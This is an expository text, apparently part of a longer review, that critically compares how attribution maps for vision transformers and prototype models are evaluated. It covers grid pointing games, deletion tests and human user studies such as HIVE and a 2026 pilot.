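Photographs don't come with a record of which pixels a network used. The grid pointing game gets around this by joining images of different classes in a grid. If a network recognises the leopard in one cell, most of the evidence for "leopard" ought to be in that cell. The score for the class shown in cell i is

score = positive credit inside cell i / positive credit in the whole grid

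Say the grid has four cells, showing a leopard, a vase, a sandwich and a sea snake. If the "leopard" map gives 6 points of positive credit to the leopard's cell and 2, 1 and 1 to the others, the score is 6/10, or 60%. Researchers do the same for the other three classes and average the four scores.

A map that doesn't depend on the class always averages 25% on such a grid. Attention rollout, for example, produces the same map for all four classes. If it puts 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its credit in the four cells, those are also its scores for the four classes, and they average 25% because the shares add up to 100%.

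The formula ignores negative credit, which penalizes noisy maps. If two neighbouring pixels of the vase get +100 and −97 for "leopard", their combined credit is 3, but the formula counts 100 points in the wrong cell. Some researchers therefore smooth the maps before scoring them.

The game measures whether a map distinguishes between classes and highlights the right picture. Strictly speaking, this is not faithfulness in any of the three senses. The game neither checks whether the credits add up to the logit nor removes anything from the image. It is somewhat related to region-faithfulness, because credit on the vase may be a sign of leakage, but a high score doesn't prove that the leopard's credit came only from the leopard's pixels.

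### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, researchers rank pixels by how much credit the map gives them, remove them in order, and record how the model's confidence in the class changes. With a good map, confidence falls quickly if they remove the highest-ranked pixels first and slowly if they remove the lowest-ranked first.

Suppose confidence starts at 1. Removing the highest-ranked pixels first lowers it to 0.5 after 12.5% of the pixels and to 0.3 after 25%. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first lowers it only to 0.95 and then 0.9. The first curve has an average height of 0.575 and the second 0.95, so the area between them is 0.375. A random ranking would give about 0. Insertion tests instead restore pixels to an empty or blurred image, and a good map makes confidence rise early.

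These tests use only the order of a map's credits. Credits of 3, 2 and 1 get the same score as credits of 100, 2 and 1, so a map can score well even if its amounts are badly wrong. The tests also remove regions cumulatively, which can hide the effect of a single region. For example, if a network takes the larger of two equal part scores, the curve stays flat until both parts are deleted.

### Birds with removable parts

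Removing a bird's beak from a photograph leaves a patch of paint, blur or noise, but a program that draws artificial birds can draw the same bird without a beak. Tomczyk and colleagues note that synthetic objects with removable parts let researchers check the claimed importance of each part against a known answer. They cite FunnyBirds, a dataset that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023.

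The known answer here is how much removing a whole part changes the logit. Suppose that removing the beak lowers the logit by 4, removing the wings lowers it by 2, and removing the tail changes nothing. A map that gives these parts credits of 5, 1 and 0 has the right order and roughly the right amounts. A map with credits of 1, 5 and 0 would mislead the user into thinking the wings mattered most.

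The network should also be trained on incomplete birds, or a bird without a beak will be as unlike its training data as a grey square. Artificial birds are much simpler than real ones, so a method that works on them may fail on photographs. The results below all come from photographs.

### Grad-CAM on B-cos transformers

Böhle and colleagues ran the grid game and a deletion test on B-cos transformers of three sizes in their 2023 preprint, testing each size with three different depths of convolutional layers in front. The post-hoc methods included Grad-CAM, rollout, Input×Gradient, the last layer's attention weights, and Sundararajan and colleagues' Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the image.

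For the grid game, they built 250 grids of four photographs each. Their transformers accept only 224 × 224-pixel images, so they shrank each grid from 448 × 448 to that size, leaving 112 × 112 pixels per photograph. For the deletion test, they zeroed up to 25% of the pixels in both orders and measured the area between the two curves.

On the same B-cos models, the built-in maps scored 2.47 times as high as rollout in the grid game and 1.99 times as high in the deletion test. Rollout was the best post-hoc method in both tests, so Grad-CAM did no better than rollout on average in either, though its exact scores appear only in plots.

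The 2.47 ratio is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline, Rollout, is weak. Rollout scores 25% in the grid game whatever the network does, so the built-in maps must have scored about 62%. Every other post-hoc method must have averaged 25% or less, which is a very poor result for a method that takes the class into account, as Grad-CAM does.

One possible reason is that the networks had trouble with images made of four shrunken photographs. Another is how researchers adapt Grad-CAM to transformers. Chefer and colleagues' version uses the class token's attention to the patches, so it may not suit Böhle and colleagues' transformers, which have no class token and average the patch tokens instead.

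The deletion result is more informative. Rollout can do well in such tests even though it ignores the class, and it was well ahead of Grad-CAM in Chefer and colleagues' masking test on ordinary transformers. Beating rollout by a factor of two in this test is therefore a real achievement, although three details of the set-up may have helped the B-cos maps:

- A B-cos map ranks single pixels, whereas rollout and Grad-CAM give one value per patch. Many small holes all over a bird may disturb a network more than the same number of missing pixels in a few blocks.
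- The six numbers that describe a real pixel in a B-cos network add up to 3. Setting all six to zero produces a pixel with no colour at all, which contributes exactly nothing to the map. The test therefore uses the same idea of absence as the built-in map.
- Böhle and colleagues tested each model on the 250 images that it classified correctly with the most confidence. They did this to treat the models equally, because less confident predictions are also less stable, but it leaves out the ambiguous images for which people most need an explanation.

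Grad-CAM again wasn't the best post-hoc method in either test when the methods were run on ordinary transformers with ordinary convolutional layers in front. Integrated Gradients did best in the grid game, and the last layer's attention did best in the deletion test. In the grid game, the built-in maps of the B-cos models scored 2.32 times as high as Integrated Gradients did on the ordinary transformers, which puts Integrated Gradients at about 27%, barely above chance. No post-hoc method therefore worked well on an ordinary transformer in this version of the game.

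### Integrated Gradients in place of Grad-CAM

Böhle and colleagues changed the grid game for the journal version. They explain that an artificial grid disturbs a transformer more than a convolutional network, because attention connects all four photographs in every layer. So they kept the photographs at full size and moved a window of 224 × 224 pixels across each grid in steps of 112 pixels. Of the nine resulting windows, four contain a single photograph, four contain halves of two photographs, and the middle one contains a quarter of each of the four photographs.

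They built 500 grids, again from images that the models classified confidently and correctly. They smoothed every map except Grad-CAM's, which is already coarse. The table shows the scores in percent. The Integrated Gradients scores come from subtracting the reported differences. Rollout scored 25% throughout.

| Model | Built-in map | Integrated Gradients, same B-cos model | Integrated Gradients, ordinary model |
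|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 69.8 | 57.6 | 39.8 |
| ViT-Small | 72.1 | 57.1 | 41.2 |
| ViT-Base | 74.6 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| ViT-Large | 74.0 | 56.3 | 41.8 |
| ViT-Tiny, convolutional stem | 86.8 | 56.5 | 40.4 |
| ViT-Small, convolutional stem | 87.4 | 57.0 | 41.5 |
| ViT-Base, convolutional stem | 86.5 | 57.9 | 42.0 |
| ViT-Large, convolutional stem | 87.3 | 57.4 | 42.0 |

The built-in maps lead Integrated Gradients by 12 to 30 points on the same model. They lead rollout by 45 to 62 points, but most of that gap only reflects that rollout produces the same map for every class. Integrated Gradients is a much fairer comparison because its maps differ by class.

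The convolutional stem raises the built-in maps' scores by 12 to 17 points but hardly changes those of Integrated Gradients. The stem seems to help mainly by making the matrix behind the built-in map easier to read. If it had simply made the networks better at keeping the photographs separate, we would expect both methods to score higher.

The windows make the game easier for every method that uses the class. When a window contains only the vase, the leopard can't affect the result, so the procedure prevents some of the errors the game might otherwise reveal. This probably explains part of the rise in Integrated Gradients' score on ordinary transformers, from about 27% in the preprint to about 41% here, although the models and the smoothing also differ.

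The table unfortunately doesn't include Grad-CAM, which had done well on convolutional networks in the same paper. Those tests used grids of nine photographs, so the chance level was 11%. The built-in maps of B-cos networks with the standard training scored between 85.6% and 93.4%. Böhle and colleagues describe Grad-CAM's results on two of these architectures as strong, though still below the built-in maps. They object that Grad-CAM explains only a fraction of the network and gives much coarser maps.

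Coarse maps are hardly a disadvantage in this game, because the last layer of a typical convolutional network still has 7 × 7 positions for each photograph, which is enough to find the right photograph. The features at each position also come mostly from nearby pixels, whereas a transformer's last tokens may contain information from the whole image. Grad-CAM's success on convolutional networks is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on transformers.

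Arya and colleagues likewise compared the built-in maps of converted networks with Grad-CAM only on two convolutional architectures, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, where the built-in maps clearly won. For converted transformers, they instead compared the built-in maps with the result of applying the B-cos formula, W(x)x, to the unconverted network. That formula gives a noisy map, much like Input×Gradient, in a network without the pressure to align its weights. The gains of 33 to 71 points they report across all architectures are therefore gains over a weak baseline.

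### AttnLRP, LeGrad and LIME

Post-hoc methods have improved since Grad-CAM, so someone choosing between an ordinary transformer and a B-cos one needs a comparison with the better ones. Maser and colleagues supply it in *Align Once*. They explained the original models with AttnLRP, Integrated Gradients, Chefer and colleagues' method and LeGrad, another method that uses attention and its gradients. They then compared these maps with the built-in maps of the aligned B-cos copies, using grids of four photographs:

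| Original model | Built-in map of aligned copy | AttnLRP | Integrated Gradients | LeGrad | Chefer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-Small | 79.6 | 52.9 | 32.8 | 31.3 | 33.6 |
| DINOv3 ViT-Base | 82.7 | 62.0 | 36.2 | 33.7 | 34.4 |
| DINOv3 ViT-Large | 80.7 | 64.7 | 38.4 | 36.7 | 40.4 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-Base | 81.0 | 54.4 | 38.8 | – | – |
| Supervised ViT-Base | 82.5 | 55.8 | 43.1 | – | – |

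In this table, AttnLRP scores far above the other post-hoc methods but 16 to 27 points below the built-in maps. The table doesn't include plain Grad-CAM, but it would probably not have done much better than Chefer and colleagues' method, which scores between 34% and 40% here and easily beat Grad-CAM in their own masking test.

The deletion test gives a less one-sided result. Maser and colleagues removed blocks of 16 × 16 pixels because several methods assign credit only to whole tokens. Removing blocks also eliminated any advantage B-cos maps may have had from ranking single pixels. Confidence fell faster for the B-cos maps than for AttnLRP or Integrated Gradients with both DINOv3 and SigLIP2.

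But on SigLIP2 the best method was LIME, a post-hoc method from 2016. It hides random groups of regions, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. LIME therefore estimates removal effects directly, and the deletion test scores those estimates. A B-cos map shows how much each pixel contributed to the logit, which can differ from how much the logit would change if the pixel were removed, as with the single B-cos unit that lost an input. If a user mainly wants to know which regions the prediction depends on, hiding regions and watching the output may be the better method for any architecture.

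### Deleting whole parts

Tomczyk and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on part-based and prototype models, removing whole regions from 200 CUB-200 test images. They ordered the regions by the contributions each model reports and compared the resulting confidence curve with one for a random order. For example, if confidence during deletion averages 52% with a random order and 40% with the reported order, the gain is 12 points.

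| Model | Deletion gain | Insertion gain |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 10.7 | 9.5 |
| ProtoPFormer | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| ProtoViT | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| PDiscoFormer | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| IsoPartFormer | 15.7 | 16.7 |

IsoPartFormer scores highest on the deletion test, but its lead over PDiscoFormer is much smaller than its lead in the correlation between reported contributions and removal effects. The deletion score depends mostly on finding the most important region early. A model can do that and still be wrong about the other regions, which may be why ProtoPNet has a gain of 10.7 despite a correlation of only 0.17.

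The regions also differ in size between models. Each ProtoViT prototype matches at most four patches, while IsoPartFormer divides the whole bird into six parts. Removing a few small patches may hardly change the prediction, whatever the order, so ProtoViT's low gain doesn't necessarily mean that it ranks its regions badly. Each Sum-of-Parts group covers a fifth of the image, so small regions don't explain why its ranking is hardly better than a random one.

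Tomczyk and colleagues also applied Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation check to IsoPartFormer. They reset the class prototypes to random values, and then the fine-tuned blocks as well. The rank correlation between the trained model's contributions and the randomised model's fell to zero on both birds and aircraft. The model was almost bound to pass, because it computes its contributions from the prototypes.

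None of these deletion and insertion tests includes Grad-CAM, so there is no direct evidence that a prototype transformer's built-in explanation is more faithful than a Grad-CAM map of the same network. Researchers could test this by running Grad-CAM on ProtoViT or PDiscoFormer, adding up its values within each region, ranking the regions by their totals, and scoring that ranking in the same way. ProtoViT's own ranking beats a random order by only 2.9 points in the deletion test, so Grad-CAM might well do better.

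### Holes in the image

Deletion tests are open to Sundararajan and colleagues' objection that the network's confidence may fall only because an image with parts removed is unlike the images it was trained on.

Comparing two orders of removing pixels partly answers this objection. Suppose the unnatural look of the holes lowers confidence by 0.2 whichever pixels are missing. Both curves then drop by 0.2, so the area between them stays the same. The gain over a random order is unchanged for the same reason.

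This works only if the holes are equally strange in both orders, and they often won't be, because the highest-ranked pixels tend to lie on the object and the lowest-ranked in the background. Holes in a bird's plumage may disrupt a network's prediction more than holes in a clear sky, even if the network never used the missing colours. A map that merely outlines the bird would then get a good score.

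A better remedy is to train the network on images with randomly missing blocks, so that images with holes are no longer unlike its training data. The tester could then remove each block on its own, which would also stop the removals from accumulating. But this would test a differently trained network, which may not use the same evidence as the original.

### A complete map can fail the grid game

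Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that the grid game can penalise an accurate map. If a pattern on the vase resembles a leopard's spots, the network may really count some of the vase's pixels towards the "leopard" logit, and a map that shows this loses points. The scores of their convolutional networks improved when they counted only the 2.5% of pixels with the largest contributions. Much of the misplaced credit therefore came from many small contributions.

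An experiment by Arya and colleagues shows that scores in the game depend little on completeness. They converted a ResNet-18 and fine-tuned it with different values of B. The built-in map scored 33.9% with B = 1 and 87.6% with B = 2. Both versions seem to have had no bias terms, in which case both maps add up exactly to the logit. The larger exponent made the map easier to read and better at finding the object without making the sum any more exact. Keeping the biases with B = 2 lowered the score to 47.2%, so removing them improves the score as well as making the sum exact.

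A crude method could get a nearly perfect score by running the network on each of the four photographs separately and spreading all the credit evenly over the one with the highest "leopard" logit. Users would learn which photograph shows the leopard, but not whether the network used the leopard's spots, its face or the grass around it.

Still, a very low score is a bad sign. The network confidently recognised each photograph when shown it alone, so most of the evidence for "leopard" should come from the leopard. If a map puts only a quarter of its credit there, either the map is wrong or the grid has changed how the network works. The game is a reasonable way to reject maps, but it is much less useful for choosing between two that both score above 80%.

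### A better map or a better network?

Many of the largest leads for built-in maps come from comparing the built-in map of one network with a post-hoc map of another, so the difference depends on the networks as well as the maps. For example, Böhle and colleagues think their deletion results on B-cos and ordinary transformers could partly reflect how stable the models are.

Deletion curves can mislead when they compare the confidence of different networks directly, as those in *Align Once* do, because some networks are more sensitive to losing any pixels at all. Suppose that removing the 10% of pixels that each network's map ranks highest lowers confidence to 0.4 in network A and 0.6 in network B. A's map seems better because its curve is lower. But if removing the same number of random pixels lowers confidence to 0.5 in A and 0.9 in B, then A's map beats a random order by only 0.1, while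 B's beats it by 0.3.

In the journal version's grid game results for ViT-Base, Integrated Gradients scores 42.1% on the ordinary network and 55.2% on the B-cos network, while the built-in map scores 74.6%. About 13 points of the 32.5-point gain come from changing the network while keeping the method, and about 19 come from changing the method.

Maser and colleagues found a similar effect with DINOv3. Three post-hoc methods, Integrated Gradients, LeGrad and Chefer and colleagues' method, scored up to about 30% higher on the aligned copy than on the original. Maser and colleagues describe these scores as surprisingly close to the built-in map's. Only AttnLRP didn't improve, perhaps because it already scored well. They conclude that B-cos networks make objects easier to locate whichever method produces the map.

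Part of the benefit that papers credit to built-in maps comes from B-cos networks. Users who can replace their model get the whole gain either way, but the distinction matters a great deal to someone who has to explain decisions that an ordinary transformer has already made. The built-in map of an aligned copy may score 20 points higher than AttnLRP, but it explains the copy's decision rather than the original model's.

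## Do the explanations help people?

A map can pass every deletion test and still be useless to the person looking at it, but researchers rarely check whether their explanations help people. Tomczyk and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Suh and colleagues, which found that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI included tests of the explanations with people. For vision transformers, the evidence comes mainly from one pilot study with 33 participants and one ranking by two medical experts. A much larger but older study covers convolutional networks.

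### HIVE: 950 people and four explanation methods

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM and three designs with built-in explanations (BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree). The 19 studies each had 50 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most participants knew little about machine learning.

The studies used two main tasks. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was right. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in the first task and 25% in the second. Kim and colleagues normally hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations, not their own knowledge of birds.

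These are the results on CUB-200, in percent. The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right class picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions, whichever explanation method they were shown. Grad-CAM made wrong predictions almost as convincing as correct ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even when the model is wrong.

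The study can't show that the explanations caused the trust, because no group saw the predictions alone. People may assume that a computer is usually right. Kim and colleagues reply that without class names or explanations, participants would have had no basis for their answers. That is true, but those answers would still have shown how much people trust a model by default.

Grad-CAM did best when people could compare four explanations side by side, so the built-in explanations had no advantage here. With Grad-CAM, participants found the right class in 71.2% of cases when the model was right. Users most need help when the model is wrong, but in those cases participants found the right class 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet, which is not much better than guessing.

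The prototype models' similarity scores also had little relation to people's judgments. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the network's scores and participants' similarity ratings was 0.06, and ProtoPNet's scores showed no significant relationship with people's ratings either. Hoffmann and colleagues had argued that such explanations make sense only if the network's scores match people's judgments about which parts look similar.

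*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE treats prototype models unfairly because it hides the similarity scores, groups the prototypes by class, and asks people to put fine-grained numbers on vague impressions. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because the full versions overwhelmed people in their pilot studies. For example, ProtoTree can take ten decision steps, but participants made only the last two. So HIVE didn't test the full score sheet, whose points add up to the logit, but a sheet that overwhelms its readers won't help them much. Bird experts might cope better, and Kim and colleagues agree that experts in a real application would make better participants.

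Participants still wanted explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it. On average, they said 6.2 points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving. Isolation lowers IsoPartFormer's accuracy by far less than that. But the explanations participants had seen hardly helped them to spot errors, so they may have overestimated how much explanations would help them.

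### Finding the right class and predicting the model

For Grad-CAM and BagNet, participants also had to say which of the four classes the model had chosen. The answer differs from the correct class only when the model is wrong. If the model mistakes a gull for a tern, an explanation that accurately shows why it favoured the tern should help people predict its choice, but may make them less likely to identify the gull.

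When participants saw Grad-CAM maps for bird photographs that the model had misclassified, they identified the model's choice 53.6% of the time and the right class only 26.4% of the time. The maps gave them some idea of what the model had decided but almost no help in judging whether it was correct.

BagNet's result is more surprising because its maps are complete and region-faithful, and the model predicts the class whose map has the highest total. Participants therefore only had to choose the map with the most red. They picked it for 50.4% of the photographs that the model classified correctly and 30.0% of those it misclassified. Kim and colleagues think the maps of the leading classes looked too similar. A small lead spread over many patches is hard for a person to see, although a computer can easily add it up.

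When people predict a model's output while looking at its explanation, the display may simply give away the answer. Printing each map's total, for example, would have let people make the prediction without using the map. Kim and colleagues describe a stricter test by Fel and colleagues, in which people first study examples of a model's predictions with explanations, then predict its output for new images without any explanation. People can do well on this test only if they have learned something general about the model.

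HIVE also casts doubt on using automatic scores in place of human studies. In Kim and colleagues' study of Grad-CAM, participants' confidence had almost no correlation with three measures of how well the maps located the object, including two versions of the pointing game. The study did not include the grid version used for B-cos networks, but there is little reason to expect that a higher grid score alone would make a map more useful.

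### The 2026 pilot with vision transformers

Tomczyk and colleagues followed HIVE's approach in a pilot study with 33 participants and photographs from CUB-200. They compared Grad-CAM with ProtoViT, PDiscoFormer and their own IsoPartFormer. Participants picked the true class from four candidates, predicted the model's decision, and rated their confidence.

| Method | Model's decision predicted (%) | True class picked (%) | Same, when the model was right (%) | Confidence when wrong | Confidence when right |
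|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 51.5 | 43.4 | 57.1 | 2.32 | 2.95 |
| ProtoViT | 46.5 | 39.4 | 54.0 | 2.42 | 2.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.4 | 40.4 | 49.0 | 2.34 | 2.70 |
| PDiscoFormer | 33.3 | 25.3 | 30.0 | 2.54 | 2.40 |

IsoPartFormer did best on every measure. Its users were also clearly more confident when they were right, but PDiscoFormer's users were slightly more confident when they were wrong.

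However, Tomczyk and colleagues report only one significant difference, between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02). They give this result right after listing all three measures, so it could apply to any of them or only to confidence. They don't claim a significant advantage over Grad-CAM or ProtoViT.

The study is too small to detect most of the other differences. The percentages are consistent with 99 trials per method, or three per person. If so, IsoPartFormer's lead over Grad-CAM in helping people pick the true class is three trials (43 against 40). Even if all trials were independent, two methods would have to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. IsoPartFormer's 13-point lead over Grad-CAM in helping people predict the model's output is just below that threshold, and a larger study should try to confirm it.

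The table also suggests that these explanations don't help much when the model is wrong. The figures are consistent with the model being right in about half of the trials. If it was, participants found the true class in only about 21% to 32% of the trials where the model was wrong. That is near the 25% expected from guessing, as in HIVE.

Tomczyk and colleagues think the results suggest that faithful explanations make a model easier to anticipate, but the order of the other methods doesn't support this very well. In the isolation audit, PDiscoFormer's reported contributions predicted removal effects better than ProtoViT's, yet people correctly predicted ProtoViT's decisions more often. The designs also differ in how many regions they show and whether they include example photographs. Either difference could matter more to a viewer than leakage.

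A better test would compare IsoPartFormer with and without isolation. Participants would see the same parts in the same display, so any difference in their answers would come from the evidence. The pilot also had no condition without explanations, so we don't know whether any of the four methods was better than no explanation.

### What medical experts preferred

In *B-Cos Aligned Transformers Learn Human-Interpretable Features*, Tran, Lahiani and colleagues trained B-cos and ordinary vision transformers on images of colon tissue and white blood cells. They chose 32 tissue images and 56 cell images at random and made heatmaps for each model. Two experts, in histology and cytology, ranked the models without knowing which was which. They judged whether each model focused on features that matter for diagnosis.

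The experts ranked the B-cos transformers above the ordinary ones (p < 0.05). For eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, the B-cos maps highlighted the divided nucleus and large pink granules that people use to recognise the cell. The ordinary transformer's maps often highlighted cell edges. Tran and colleagues showed the experts all the available maps, so they could not have picked only the flattering ones.

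The experts saw the last layer's attention and maps from Chefer and colleagues' method, both of which are post-hoc, but not the B-cos contribution map that adds up the evidence for a class. The study is therefore evidence about B-cos networks, not about their built-in explanations. It also can't show that pathologists in general would agree, because the significant result across 88 images comes from the opinions of only two people.

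Tran and colleagues' conclusion that the B-cos models are "significantly more trustworthy" goes too far, because the ranking measured plausibility, meaning whether the maps matched what experts look for. If the ordinary transformer did rely on cell edges, a map that showed this would be accurate and would warn the expert about a dubious model, but it would rank low. A third expert suspected that the ordinary transformer had overfitted to patterns in the dataset that might raise its accuracy.

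The B-cos transformers trained from scratch were less accurate, by 1 to 2 points on tissue and about 3 points on blood cells. Training them with binary cross-entropy seemed to make the maps easier to interpret but lowered accuracy on blood cells by another 4 to 5 points. The better-looking maps therefore sometimes came from the less accurate model. With the Swin Transformer, however, which limits attention to small windows, the B-cos version was more accurate on tissue and about as accurate on blood cells, and the experts again preferred its maps.

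In *B-cos LM* (2025), five annotators also rated B-cos explanations significantly higher than those from three post-hoc methods applied to an ordinary language model. They looked at explanations for 50 texts and rated how understandable each explanation was and how much they agreed with it. But the study used only texts for which both models predicted the same label, and the annotators didn't have to predict a model's answer or find an error. Preferences matter because doctors may ignore a tool whose explanations they dislike, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis could do more harm than a confusing one.

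### Grid patterns in chest X-rays

Sometimes an exact map is hard to use because of how it looks. Kleinmann, Agnihotri and Keuper (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Anti-Aliased B-cos Networks*, found that B-cos maps of chest X-rays often had a grid pattern, which they consider unacceptable in a clinic. They traced it to aliasing, an error that convolutions can cause when they shrink an image by computing a value only at every second position. For example, if a fine pattern alternates between 1 and 0, keeping every second value gives all ones or all zeros, depending on where the sampling starts.

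Kleinmann and colleagues changed the network because the grid was part of its computation, and smoothing the finished picture would only have hidden it. Their version computes the convolution at every position, then removes fine detail before shrinking the result. BlurPool does this by averaging neighbouring values, which turns the alternating pattern into 0.5 everywhere. FLCPooling removes the frequencies too high for the smaller output to represent.

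The example maps look much cleaner, but the measurements are mixed. Kleinmann and colleagues first reported that FLCPooling consistently scored best in a pointing game based on boxes drawn around the disease. The results are less favourable in the supplement to a later version, which uses a related method called ASAP. In the main pneumonia experiment, the pointing game's precision fell from 24.1% to 20.1% with BlurPool and 21.1% with ASAP. The overlap between the most strongly highlighted area and the boxes rose from 4.7% to 10.6% with BlurPool and 9.6% with ASAP, but remained very low.

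These results are for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Kleinmann and colleagues also trained a vision transformer with a convolutional stem, but they didn't analyse its explanations in depth or establish how anti-aliasing would affect them. Similar grids could appear in B-cos transformers whose stems shrink the image in the same way.

To test whether a map improves diagnosis, researchers would have to give radiologists the same X-rays and model predictions with and without the maps, include enough cases that the model gets wrong, and count how many of the model's errors the radiologists catch. Cleaner pictures and better overlap with the boxes can't establish that a map improves diagnosis.
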